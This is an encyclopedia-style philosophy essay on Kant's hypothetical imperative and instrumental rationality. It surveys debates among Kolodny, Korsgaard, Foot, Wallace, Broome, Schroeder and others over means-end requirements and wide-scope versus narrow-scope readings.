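# Kant's hypothetical imperative and purely instrumental rationality

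## Kant's two kinds of imperative

A hypothetical imperative is a command to do something as a means to an end that one wills or might will, such as "if you want to catch the early train, set an alarm". The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave the idea its classic statement. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he contrasted it with the categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever ends one has, and argued that only categorical imperatives could express moral duty.

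Philosophers now discuss hypothetical imperatives mostly under the heading of instrumental rationality, the adoption of suitable means to one's ends. Nearly everyone agrees that this is part of acting rationally, but it may not be all of it. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) that if it were, a person whose ends morality did not serve could refuse to act morally without being irrational. Kant thought that rationality requires more than that. He also thought that hypothetical imperatives needed almost no explanation, but later philosophers have found much more to argue about in them than he expected.

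### Commands to a will that can fail

Kant holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act on its idea of a law, that is, on principle. He calls this capacity the will, and since it takes reason to get from a principle to an action, he identifies the will with practical reason. A being governed entirely by reason would always choose what it recognised as good. But human beings also have inclinations, desires that depend on sensation, and these do not always agree with reason. A principle of reason therefore acts as a constraint on a human will. Kant calls the principle, in this role, a command, and he calls the formula of the command an imperative, which is expressed by the word "ought".

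Kant holds that no imperatives apply to a perfectly good will, such as the divine will or any other "holy will". The laws of the good hold for a holy will just as much as for ours, but "ought" does not apply to it because it is already in harmony with the law. An imperative applies only to someone who might not comply, either because he does not know that the action is good or because he knows it and acts on a contrary principle. This condition later causes trouble for Kant's own account of means and ends.

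Kant defines a hypothetical imperative as one that presents an action as necessary for attaining something else that one wills or might will. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, with no further end in view. Kolodny and Brunero illustrate the first with "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", the American admission test. Someone can ignore this command if taking the test would serve none of their ends. Their categorical example is "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance", which applies to a bystander whether or not helping serves any of the bystander's ends.

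An imperative is hypothetical when its condition is an end someone wills, whether or not it contains the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* points out that "If you're happy and you know it, clap your hands" is not hypothetical in this sense, because being happy and knowing it are states a person is in, not ends they have set themselves. Conversely, Kant observes that "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" sounds unconditional, but a speaker might mean only that liars lose people's trust when they are found out, in which case it is advice about self-interest.

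An end here is something an agent wills or intends to bring about. Means are the actions that help to bring it about, though they need not cause it in the ordinary sense. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, but playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference fulfils a precondition for attending. Kolodny and Brunero count all of these as means.

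### Skill, prudence and morality

Kant sorts imperatives further by the ends they presuppose. Rules of skill serve ends that a person may or may not have. Anything a rational being can bring about could become somebody's end, so there is no limit to the number of these rules. Every science has a practical part that supplies them. The rules concern how to achieve an end, not whether the end is good. Kant writes that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are "of equal worth" insofar as each set achieves its purpose perfectly. He also criticizes in passing parents who have their children learn many useful things for ends they might one day adopt, but neglect to train their judgement of which ends are worth adopting.

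Failing to intend the necessary means is the same kind of mistake whether the end is good or bad. As Kolodny and Brunero note, a doctor who will not intend what he believes necessary to heal his patient is incoherent in the same way as a poisoner who is too squeamish to intend what he believes necessary to kill his victim. Anything wrong with the poisoner's end is a separate fault.

Kant holds that every human being wills their own happiness by natural necessity, and he calls skill in choosing the means to it prudence. The precepts of prudence are still hypothetical, because they recommend actions only for the sake of happiness. They differ from rules of skill because we can presuppose that everyone has the end they serve. Kant therefore calls rules of skill "problematic", since their end is merely possible, and precepts of prudence "assertoric", since their end is actual.

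Kant concludes that precepts for pursuing happiness, an end everyone has, do not strictly speaking command at all. He understands happiness as a maximum of well-being in one's present and every future condition, but a person can form an idea of it only piecemeal, from experience. Kant calls it "an ideal not of reason but of imagination". Wealth may bring a person worry and envy, and greater insight may only show him evils that he cannot avoid. A long life may be a long misery, and good health may tempt him into excesses from which poor health had kept him. He would have to be omniscient to know what would make him truly happy. He therefore has only counsels, about diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which experience shows to promote welfare on average.

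The only obstacle is that happiness is a vague end. If anyone could specify the means to happiness with certainty, Kant adds, a precept of prudence would work exactly like a rule of skill. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper in defence of his theory, describes people as continually interpreting this vague end through larger and more definite ones, such as health or a rewarding profession. Somebody who has settled on long-term health as part of his happiness, and who can secure it only by losing weight, faces a fairly definite demand. Kant's argument rules out a general command to do whatever makes one happy, but it does not rule out this more specific demand.

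Moral imperatives presuppose no end of this kind. They command conduct directly, and the essential good of that conduct lies in the disposition behind it, "whatever the result may be". Kant calls only these imperatives laws, because a law must hold unconditionally and one must follow it even against inclination.

### Willing the end and willing the means

Kant next asks how each sort of imperative is possible, meaning how to understand the constraint on the will that it expresses, not how anyone manages to carry it out. For rules of skill, he answers in a single sentence that has since attracted a large literature: whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions, the means to it that are indispensably necessary and in his power.

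To will an end is to have chosen it or committed oneself to it, not merely to wish for it. Early in the book Kant contrasts "a mere wish" with "the summoning of all the means in his power". The contrast matters because wanting something and doing nothing to get it is not irrational. Kolodny and Brunero give the example of someone who wants a BMW but has no intention of taking the kind of job that would pay for one.

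The qualification about reason's "decisive influence" limits the claim to agents in whom reason prevails. It also locates the possible failure in the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Kant explains that, on his view, a person makes an error of rationality by failing to will the necessary means, but not merely by failing to take them or by not feeling like taking them.

"Indispensably necessary" excludes means that have a substitute. A traveller who intends to reach Alaska and knows that a flight would get him there need not intend to fly, because he may prefer to go by sea. The means must also be in the agent's power, since it would be pointless to demand that he will an action he cannot perform. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* points out that this condition also implies that no one can consistently will an end while holding that no means to it is available.

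Kant's sentence refers to means that are necessary, but it should refer to means that the agent believes are necessary. People can coherently fail to will a necessary step they have never heard of, but it is incoherent for them to refuse a step they believe is necessary, even if they are mistaken. Kolodny and Brunero credit this point to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. We can call the corrected principle the means-end requirement. A person violates it by intending an end and believing a means is necessary to it, but not intending the means.

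### Why one imperative seemed easy and the other hard

Kant thinks the sentence needs no special discussion because it is analytic as far as willing is concerned. In his sense, a proposition is analytic if its predicate only states what its subject already contains, as in "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic if the predicate adds something. Kant argues that when I will an object as my own effect, I already think of myself as the cause that will produce it, and so as using means, and that the imperative only makes this thought explicit.

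Kant's example comes from geometry. To bisect a line on a sure principle, one must draw two intersecting arcs from its endpoints. That proposition is synthetic, and nobody could find it by examining the concept of willing. But if I know that only this construction will work, then it is analytic that if I completely will the bisection, I also will the construction. For Kant, thinking of something as an effect that I can produce in a certain way is the same thought as thinking of myself as acting in that way. (His "if I know" comes close to the correction about belief.) We therefore have to discover which means produce an end, but the step from willing the end to willing the known means adds nothing new.

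The categorical imperative cannot be explained this way. It is supposed to hold whatever one wills, so there is no prior act of willing from which to extract the action. It must connect the action directly with the will of a rational being, even though the concept of such a will does not contain that action, and it is therefore synthetic. It must also be a priori, or knowable independently of experience, because it is supposed to be necessary for every rational being, and experience shows only what people actually do. Kant had already devoted the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) to how theoretical propositions can be both synthetic and a priori, and he expects a practical one to be no less difficult to explain.

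Examples from experience cannot establish even that there are categorical imperatives, let alone how they are possible. Suppose a man keeps a promise even though doing so harms him greatly. Fear of disgrace, or some obscure worry about other dangers, may have moved him without anyone noticing, and no observation can prove that a cause was absent. Kant thinks he can still derive the content of the categorical imperative from its concept alone. It requires us to act only on a maxim, a personal principle of action, that we can at the same time will as a universal law. A hypothetical imperative, by contrast, has no content until someone supplies the end. Kant does not try to prove that the categorical imperative binds us until the last part of the book.

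### The puzzle about failure

The easy half of this account, the hypothetical imperative, is less secure than it looks. If willing an end already includes willing the means, nobody could will an end without willing the means. But Kant defines an imperative as addressed to a will that may fail to comply. If failure were impossible, the "ought" would not apply, and every human will would be what Kant calls a holy will with respect to means and ends.

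Most interpreters defend Kant by appealing to his qualification about reason. They take the analytic claim to be that a *rational* agent who wills the end wills the means, so someone less than fully rational can will the end, fail to will the means, and be open to criticism for it. Wooram Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, reports an orthodox consensus that Kant's proposition expresses a normative principle about how people ought to reason, not how they do, but proposes another reading.

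*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* shows how the "ought" might arise in practice. A man is determined to lose twenty pounds and concludes that the only way is to give up chocolate. His own resolution makes it necessary for him to want to give it up. But he does not automatically want to, because he keeps feeling a strong urge to eat some, so he experiences the necessity as a demand. The description is convincing, but it works only if the man still wills the end while he wavers over the means, which the simple reading of "analytic" rules out. The necessity must therefore be rational, which raises the question of where its authority comes from. Korsgaard, for instance, traces it to a commitment involved in willing an end. It is also unsettled whether someone who wills an end is required to will the means, or only required not to will the end while refusing the means.

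Some philosophers instead accept that violating the instrumental norm is impossible. Stephen Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, argues that people must be able to violate a genuine norm, and that versions of the instrumental norm that meet this condition fail another, which he calls "reasonable expectation". His argument against the possibility of violation starts close to Kant. Anyone who intends an end intends to do whatever it requires, and so wills "the necessary means" under that general description. This general intention still differs from an intention to do some particular thing. Finlay tries to close the gap with the example of a man who aims to spot a kitten and believes that he must turn on the light to do so. As long as he believes this, his efforts to do what is necessary will track the goal of turning on the light. Finlay identifies intending with such tracking, and concludes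 that the man already intends to turn on the light.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, the volume in which Finlay's essay appeared, contains a good reply. The man's efforts will track the light only if he has put his intention and his belief together, which is the inference the norm demands. People can fail to draw this inference, so Finlay has shown at most that someone who has drawn it intends the means.

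Lee (2022) argues more broadly, in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, that no one can violate a requirement of coherence while meeting the conditions for being subject to it. On Lee's view, these requirements describe how beliefs and intentions operate, or when it makes sense to attribute them to someone, and are not norms. The dieter with chocolate in his hand is a test case. Someone who thinks violation is impossible must say that at that moment he has stopped intending to lose weight, has stopped believing that chocolate stands in the way, or does intend to abstain after all. One of these will sometimes be true, but it is much harder to believe that one of them always is. The ordinary description, that he still means to lose weight and is being irrational, has no obvious defect.

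Finlay is responding to an argument made by some critics of the view that all reasons depend on desires. They argue that even a reason to take the means to one's ends presupposes a norm that does not depend on desire, and that once defenders of the view accept one such norm, they have no principled ground for excluding others. If there is no instrumental norm, this argument loses its first premise.

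## Whether practical reason is only about means

Finlay answers critics of instrumentalism, the view that practical reason concerns only the means to ends that reason itself does not set. If instrumentalism is true, reasoning can show a poisoner that his dose is too small, but it cannot show him that he should leave his victim alone unless doing so would serve something else he wants.

Some simple versions of the view are clearly false. Failing to intend the means to one's ends cannot be the only way for intentions to be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do, or to intend two things that one believes cannot both happen. The principle that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it cannot be the whole truth about normative reasons (considerations that count in favour of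 an action), because there would then be no reasons for ends to pass on, and so no reasons at all. An instrumentalist has to say where reasons start. The usual answer is that they start with desire, so that people have reason to do what helps to bring about something they want, and no other reasons.

### Hume, Foot and the case for instrumentalism

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He held that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. He argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. Beliefs represent the world, but a passion is an "original existence" that copies nothing. If a man who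 would sacrifice the world for his finger has no false beliefs about either, then on Hume's view he makes no error of reason.

Many later philosophers have reached a similar position from naturalism, the view that the world contains only the sorts of things that science describes. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain the position's appeal. Criticizing someone's ends seems to require standards of value that hold independently of what anyone wants, and these are harder to fit into a scientific picture than facts about desires and causes. Reasoning about what to do can also move people to act, which is easier to understand if it starts from something that already motivates them. Finally, some reasons plainly vary with desire. A person who loves dancing has a reason to go to the dance that a person who detests it lacks. This last point gives the position only limited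 support, because desires could affect some reasons without being the source of all of them.

Morality is the obvious difficulty for the view that practical reason is only about means, since moral rules apply to people whatever they want. Philippa Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, argued that this shows much less than Kant's followers supposed, because the rules of etiquette and of clubs apply in the same way. A man who talks with his mouth full breaks a rule of etiquette even if he cares nothing for manners, but we do not conclude that he must have a reason to care. Foot considered the reply that moral considerations, unlike etiquette, necessarily give everyone reasons. But a defender of Kant has to establish this, and it does not follow from the fact that moral rules apply to everyone. She concluded that moral judgments "have no better claim to be categorical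 imperatives" than statements about etiquette. According to Bruce Hauptli's lecture notes on the paper (2013), she explained that morality feels more binding because people are taught it differently.

Foot's argument works against anyone who infers that a rule gives people reasons merely because it applies to them. To show that moral considerations fail to give people reasons, she also needed a premise about where reasons come from. She later identified this premise, writing that she had still held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and had taken it for granted that reasons depend on desires. She came to reject that theory. Even in 1972 she was not a thorough instrumentalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she thought it irrational not to want what is evidently in one's own interest.

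### The tortoise who will not infer

James Dreier argues for instrumentalism without starting from a theory of desire. In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), he adapts a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Carroll's tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two claims are true then the two sides must be equal, but the tortoise still does not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises would never help, because the tortoise draws no inferences from the premises he has.

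A woman might intend to keep her teeth and believe that she must see a dentist to do so, yet not intend to go because she never reasons from ends to means. Persuading her to adopt the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that we could not give such a person reasons for anything. He takes accepting instrumental rationality to be a condition of being receptive to reasons at all, and infers that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

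Dreier is probably right about the condition, but his conclusion does not follow from it. A person who cannot get from ends to means cannot act on the fact that a stranger is drowning, since she will never get as far as throwing a rope. This shows that she needs a certain capacity to act on reasons, wherever they come from, not that her reason for throwing the rope is some desire of hers. The same goes for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the original tortoise shows that people have reason to believe only what they are disposed to infer, because the available evidence might give them a reason whether or not they draw the conclusion. Brunero (2005) also rejects Dreier's use of the paradox, taking the regress to show only that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means.

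Peter Railton draws a more modest lesson from the tortoise. He imagines a sceptic who asks why he should comply with the norms of practical rationality. If the sceptic is asking whether compliance would advance his ends, he is already relying on instrumental rationality, and the regress shows that he cannot treat it as just one more end he might drop. But the sceptic can grant that he has a capacity for means-end reasoning, and is using it now, and still ask why he ought to use it.

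### Hume and the burning hotel

Instrumentalism is often called the Humean view, but Hume may not have held it. He argues that passions cannot be unreasonable because they do not represent anything, and the same argument applies to intentions and actions. Suppose a driver intends to reach Memphis and stays on a highway that he wrongly believes will take him there. For Hume, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable, not the intention to stay on the highway. Hume therefore has requirements on belief but no means-end requirement. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard all read him as a sceptic about practical reason in general, though Kieran Setiya has objected to this reading. If the sceptical reading is right, nobody can cite Hume to support the view that instrumental rationality is the one genuine requirement on the will.

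The philosopher John Broome describes a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. The man intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is clearly instrumentally irrational. This is a problem for Hume, who would have to say either that no such man could exist or that he is not irrational. Less extreme cases are common, because rage, depression, distraction and grief can all stop people from intending what they know to be necessary without changing what they believe.

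Hume's account also wrongly counts the driver on the wrong highway as instrumentally irrational. His intentions fit his beliefs, and if he had good evidence about the road, he may not be irrational at all. An instrumentalist who wants to criticize the man on the windowsill and excuse the driver therefore needs a requirement on the will itself.

### Korsgaard's argument about ends

Korsgaard (1997) observes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that most philosophers have thought it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and have argued only about whether it requires anything more. She asks what makes this requirement binding. She thinks an "ought" about means needs explaining as much as a moral one does, and that the usual explanations fail.

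Empiricists tend to explain the requirement to take the means to our ends by pointing out that people are in fact motivated to do so. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that this turns the requirement into a prediction. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would be motivated to go if you understood what was at stake. This is the "ought" we use when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he is not home, something has gone wrong, but he need not have failed to do anything that reason required. And even if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticized, reason would not require them to do it. Hubin (2001) reports in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* that some critics liken Humean instrumentalism to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what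 would happen anyway, so he is never disobeyed but has no real authority.

Rationalists say instead that it is simply a fact that we ought to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard objects that this does not explain how the fact can motivate anyone. In later work she supports the objection with an argument based on Lewis Carroll's tortoise. If I ask why I should apply this fact to my actions, telling me the further fact that I ought to apply it does not help. A rationalist can reply that anyone who asks why they should do what they ought to do has not understood "ought". This reply seems fair, but a believer in moral facts can give the same reply, so it gives the means-end requirement no special standing.

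Hampton also argues against the naturalist case for instrumentalism. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain it, if the means-end requirement is genuine, people who violate it are open to criticism whether or not they want to comply with it, so it is an objective norm. A philosopher who rejects moral requirements because science leaves no room for objective norms has the same reason to reject this one. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, makes a similar point in Kant's terms. The command to exercise holds only for people who will to be healthy or have some similar end. But the general principle that one must take the means to the ends one wills holds for every rational being, so it is not itself hypothetical. Thomas Hill, another interpreter of Kant, disagrees. He classes the principle as hypothetical because it prescribes nothing specific until we know a person's ends. Hampton's point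 holds under either classification, since Hill agrees that any fully rational person would follow the principle.

Finlay avoids this problem by denying that such a general norm exists and offering a desire-based account of individual requirements to pursue means. This keeps instrumentalism consistent with naturalism. But his claim that nobody can violate an instrumental norm is as hard to believe in the case of the man on the windowsill as it was in the case of the dieter.

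Korsgaard's own explanation starts from Kant's distinction between willing an end and merely wanting it. Willing an end, she writes, "just is committing yourself to realizing the end", and the commitment extends to the means. People who will an end necessarily have this commitment, but they can fail to act on it. They are then irrational by a standard they have set for themselves. In *The Myth of Egoism* Korsgaard compares this to the rules of grammar, which describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English but which speakers can still break.

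The last step of Korsgaard's argument concerns our reasons for pursuing an end. Suppose a woman has resolved to write a novel, but this morning she would rather stay in bed. If the only thing in favour of the novel is that she wanted to write it yesterday, it is hard to see why yesterday's desire should prevail over today's. Korsgaard argues that to stay committed through distraction and weakness, the woman must regard the end as good in some way and think that she has a reason to pursue it. Korsgaard concludes that a requirement to take the means to our ends presupposes normative principles that direct us to adopt certain ends, so it cannot be the only requirement of practical reason.

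The argument also counts against the move many economists and philosophers make from "take the means to your ends" to "satisfy as many of your desires as possible", which makes instrumentalism look richer than it is. The instrumental principle does not favour any end, so it cannot require an addict to prefer his overall satisfaction to heroin. Defenders of the move sometimes say that he does not "really" want the heroin, as we might say of someone about to drink white vinegar in the belief that it is vodka. Korsgaard points out that the cases are quite different, because the drinker is mistaken about what is in the glass, while the addict knows what he is taking and wants it. Calling his desire unreal is a judgment about what he ought to want, and instrumental reasoning alone cannot support that judgment.

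### Ends pursued against one's own judgment

Korsgaard's last step depends on the psychological claim that people who will an end see something good in it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, denies this. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books, without believing that this is at all good or justified. The resolution is still his own, and it sets a goal that he could fail to reach, for example by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen. The means-end requirement also seems to apply to it. If he believes that he must fetch matches to burn the books and does not intend to fetch them, he is as incoherent as someone who fails to intend the necessary means to a worthier end.

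Korsgaard considers a similar figure, a "heroic existentialist" who chooses an end without supposing that it is independently good. She holds that such a person must at least regard his own choice as giving him a reason. Wallace disagrees, because the book-burner can remind himself of what he has resolved to do without treating the resolution as a justification. Someone who thinks he should not be buying rum may even keep looking for it after finding the first shop closed and the second out of stock. Short-term intentions of this kind are common, though Wallace accepts that such intentions are a poor basis for longer plans. If I believed that I ought to work next Saturday, I would hope not to carry out an intention to stay at home and watch the game.

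Wallace supports his view by contrasting intention with belief. It is paradoxical to assert "P is true, but I don't believe it", but not to assert "I really ought to do x, but I'm going to do y instead". Believing something commits a person to its truth, but intending to do something does not seem to commit a person to its being worth doing. This is persuasive, and it means that the means-end requirement cannot apply because a person endorses the end. Wallace tries to explain the requirement through the beliefs that go with intending. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, people who intend an end believe that it is possible. They cannot consistently believe this if they also believe that the end is impossible without an intention they know they lack.

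Even if Wallace were wrong about the book-burner, the argument would still have a gap. Korsgaard's claim about commitment shows at most that people who will an end *think* they have a reason to pursue it, and they may be mistaken. A poisoner may sincerely believe that his victim deserves to die when there is no reason at all to kill him. He is still incoherent if he intends the killing but not the means he believes necessary.

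Her conclusion is much stronger if it is about reasons for the means. As Wallace and Kiesewetter note, it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to do something just because a worthless end requires it. If they could, people could create reasons for themselves simply by adopting ends they had no reason to adopt. Korsgaard states in her 2024 paper that without a reason to will the end, there is no reason to take the means. One can accept this and still hold that people with worthless ends are required to be coherent.

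Korsgaard also has an argument that does not depend on endorsement. She argues that someone who never conforms to the instrumental principle, because fear, laziness or low spirits always stop her, does not will any end. She is moved by one desire after another, and there is no agent distinct from those desires. This seems right about a person who always fails. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that the argument gives no reason to conform on any particular occasion, because agency can survive a single lapse. The man on the windowsill dies because of his lapse, but he remains an irrational agent until the fire reaches him. Perhaps a lapse is a partial failure to exercise the will, as Korsgaard's comparison with grammar suggests. That would describe what is wrong with the lapse without explaining why he must avoid it.

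### From reasons for ends to moral reasons

If Korsgaard is right that there can be reasons for means only if there are reasons for ends, this refutes the version of instrumentalism that recognises no principle except "take the means", but not the view that desires themselves give us reasons to pursue their objects. Someone who holds that view has a principle about which ends are worth pursuing, and so can no longer claim to assume nothing beyond efficiency. But the principle may still be true, and it gives no reason to be moral to anyone whose desires morality does not serve.

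A person can also have reasons for an end without being *required* to adopt it, whereas the 1997 paper says there must be required ends. A woman might have equally good reasons to write a novel and to learn the cello, and be free to do either. Once she has chosen the novel, she has a reason to buy paper, even though she wasn't required to choose the novel.

Ends that reason requires need not be moral ones. In 1972, Foot held that reason requires concern for one's own interests but does not require morality. Korsgaard's reading of Kant also allows non-moral reasons for adopting ends. She takes him to hold that a person's reason for adopting an optional end, such as getting fit, comes from prudence or self-love, namely that satisfying the inclination will make her happy. Morality limits which ends she may adopt but does not supply this reason.

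A Kantian needs a separate argument to get from reasons for ends to the moral law. In Korsgaard's reconstruction of Kant's argument, a rational will cannot regard anything outside itself as determining its choices. But the will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so it must have a law of its own. The only law left is to act on principles that have the form of universal law, which is the categorical imperative. This argument relies on claims about freedom and causality that someone can reject while accepting that there are reasons for ends. Judgments about reasons are general to some extent, but often only slightly. In Wallace's example, a man who thinks that being in the mood for an action film gives him a reason to see one is committed to thinking the same on other evenings, other things being equal, but this does not commit him to keeping his promises.

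## What the means-end requirement demands

Philosophers who accept a means-end requirement disagree about what it requires. Suppose a student intends to pass a test and believes she will pass only if she intends to study, but does not intend to study. She could end the conflict by forming the intention to study, by giving up her intention to pass, or by ceasing to believe that she must intend to study in order to pass. Some philosophers think she is required to intend to study. Others think she is required only to end the conflict, which any of the three changes would do.

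### Two readings of the requirement

Let E stand for "she intends to pass", B for "she believes that she will pass only if she intends to study", and M for "she intends to study". R(…) means that rationality requires whatever is inside the brackets, and the arrow means "if … then". The two readings are:

- Narrow scope: (E and B) → R(M). If she intends to pass and believes that this takes an intention to study, then rationality requires her to intend to study.
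- Wide scope: R((E and B) → M). Rationality requires that if she has the end and the belief, she also intends to study. This is equivalent to R(not-E or not-B or M).

The names refer to how much of the sentence falls within the scope of "requires". A person can have or lack the end, the belief and the intention to study, which gives eight combinations. The readings classify them as follows.

| Intends to pass | Believes she must intend to study | Intends to study | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
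|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | complies | complies |
| yes | yes | no | violates | violates |
| yes | no | yes | does not apply | complies |
| yes | no | no | does not apply | complies |
| no | yes | yes | does not apply | complies |
| no | yes | no | does not apply | complies |
| no | no | yes | does not apply | complies |
| no | no | no | does not apply | complies |

Both readings rule out the same single combination, so nobody can settle the dispute by finding an incoherence that only one of them rules out. They differ over the last six rows, where the student lacks the end or the belief. On the wide-scope reading she meets the requirement in all six, while on the narrow-scope reading no requirement applies to her.

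Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, explains the difference between complying with a requirement and escaping it with a law against turning right at a red light in New York. A New York driver who waits at the light complies with the law. A driver in Cairo who turns right on red neither breaks the law nor complies with it, because it doesn't apply to her. A New Yorker who drives to a place where the law doesn't apply has escaped it rather than complied with it. Giving up the test is an escape of this kind on the narrow-scope reading, but counts as compliance on the wide-scope reading.

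Schroeder adds that everyone accepts the wide-scope claim in a weak sense. If a woman ought to post a letter, she will not have done everything she ought to do unless she posts it or burns it, but burning it satisfies no obligation. Defenders of the wide-scope reading make the stronger claim that a student who gives up the test satisfies a requirement.

### The argument from bad ends

The main argument for the wide-scope reading concerns bad ends. Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, it follows that rationality requires him to intend the killing, an inference philosophers call "detaching" the command from its condition. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this result "bootstrapping" because the ruler seems to have created an obligation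 to kill simply by adopting an end.

On the wide-scope reading, a command to intend the killing cannot be derived from the ruler's end and belief. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, compares this to an argument about necessity. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But if the cat is on the mat, it does not follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat, since the cat might have been elsewhere. Similarly, the ruler must either intend the killing or change his end or his belief, but having that end and belief does not require him to intend the killing, since he can give up power.

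Thomas Hill's *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973) attributed the wide-scope reading to Kant, and John Broome's *Normative Requirements* (1999) defended it independently of Kant. Hill also favored this reading because, on the narrow-scope reading, a hypothetical imperative would require the ruler to will the killing while the categorical imperative forbade it, and Kant would not have accepted that reason issues contradictory commands.

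The argument from bad ends needs the premise that people ought to do what rationality requires. Someone who rejects this premise can say that rationality requires the ruler to intend the killing, but that he has no reason to intend it.

The wide-scope reading may not avoid bootstrapping completely either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who cannot give up his intention or his belief, so he can be coherent only by intending the killing. If one ought to take the necessary means to whatever one ought to do, then he ought to intend it. But this principle is disputed. In a well-known example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but even then he would almost certainly never write the review. Many people think he ought to decline, and if they are right, the principle is false.

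Raz (2005) raises another objection in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. He holds that anyone with a reason to bring about one thing or another has a reason to bring about each of them. If so, a reason to be coherent gives the ruler a reason to intend the killing even if he could easily give up power. Broome replies that you could stop feeling hungry this afternoon either by eating a sandwich or by killing yourself, and that this gives you no reason to kill yourself. Raz accepts that it does. A defense of his answer could be that the reason sounds absurd only because other reasons vastly outweigh it, but a wide-scoper could then say the same about the ruler's reason to kill. Rippon rejects Raz's principle, arguing that people can have a reason to make "this or that" true without having a reason for either part. This seems right, and Raz's objection fails without the principle.

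### Unequal ways out

A different objection is that the three ways out do not seem equally rational. Suppose the student notices that she has no intention of studying and, for that reason alone, stops believing that she needs to. This is wishful thinking, but on the wide-scope reading she has complied with the requirement just as fully as if she had decided to study.

Brunero, Broome and Jonathan Way reply that the means-end requirement does not have to explain everything that can go wrong here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains, they hold that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others. One such rule could forbid basing a belief about what a test demands on one's lack of interest in studying for it. The student could have rationally dropped the same belief if she had looked at the syllabus and found that she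 already knew everything on it, so the objection is only to how she reached her new state of mind.

The narrow-scope reading does not capture the contrast any better. It treats giving up the test and giving up the belief as equally good ways to escape the requirement, although giving up the test may be sensible. Defenders of either reading need an additional explanation of why the wishful student is at fault.

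### Which reading was Kant's?

Schroeder (2005) argues in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that Kant held the narrow-scope view. The wide-scope requirement binds every rational agent, whatever ends they have, so it looks like a categorical imperative. But Kant thought moral commands were harder to explain than hypothetical ones because they do not presuppose anything about a person's ends. If every hypothetical imperative depended on a universal command, that contrast would disappear.

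Schroeder also points to Kant's distinction between problematic imperatives, whose end is merely possible, and assertoric ones, whose end is actual. On the wide-scope reading, the requirement applies whether or not anyone has the end, while on the narrow-scope reading there is no command until someone does. In an introduction to the *Critique of Judgment* that he left unpublished, Kant called the expression "problematic imperatives" contradictory, as one would expect if he held the narrow-scope view. Finally, Kant claims to derive hypothetical imperatives from the concept of willing an end, but a requirement that binds people with no relevant end would have to come from the concept of an agent.

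This leaves Kant with the problem of the ruler. Schroeder's solution relies on Kant's distinction between *Willkür*, the general capacity for choice, and *Wille*, the capacity to give oneself laws. The ruler can choose a murderous end, but he cannot will it in the second sense, so no command to kill follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would leave Kant with no account of incoherence in the pursuit of bad ends. A poisoner who shrinks from the necessary dose would not have willed his end, so he would violate no requirement. This is a serious problem because Kant himself treats the poisoner's rules and the physician's as the same kind of thing. Rippon's *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?* (2014) responds to the textual arguments, contending that all three of Kant's claims are compatible with the wide-scope view.

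Kant says at 4:420, in the standard numbering of his works, that if an action is necessary only for some optional purpose, we can always be released from the precept by giving up the purpose, whereas an unconditional command leaves us no such freedom. This remark seems to bear directly on the question, and it fits the narrow-scope reading well. On that reading, once the student gives up the test, rationality no longer requires her to intend to study, so "released" is a natural word. On the wide-scope reading, the requirement still applies to her, and she has satisfied it.

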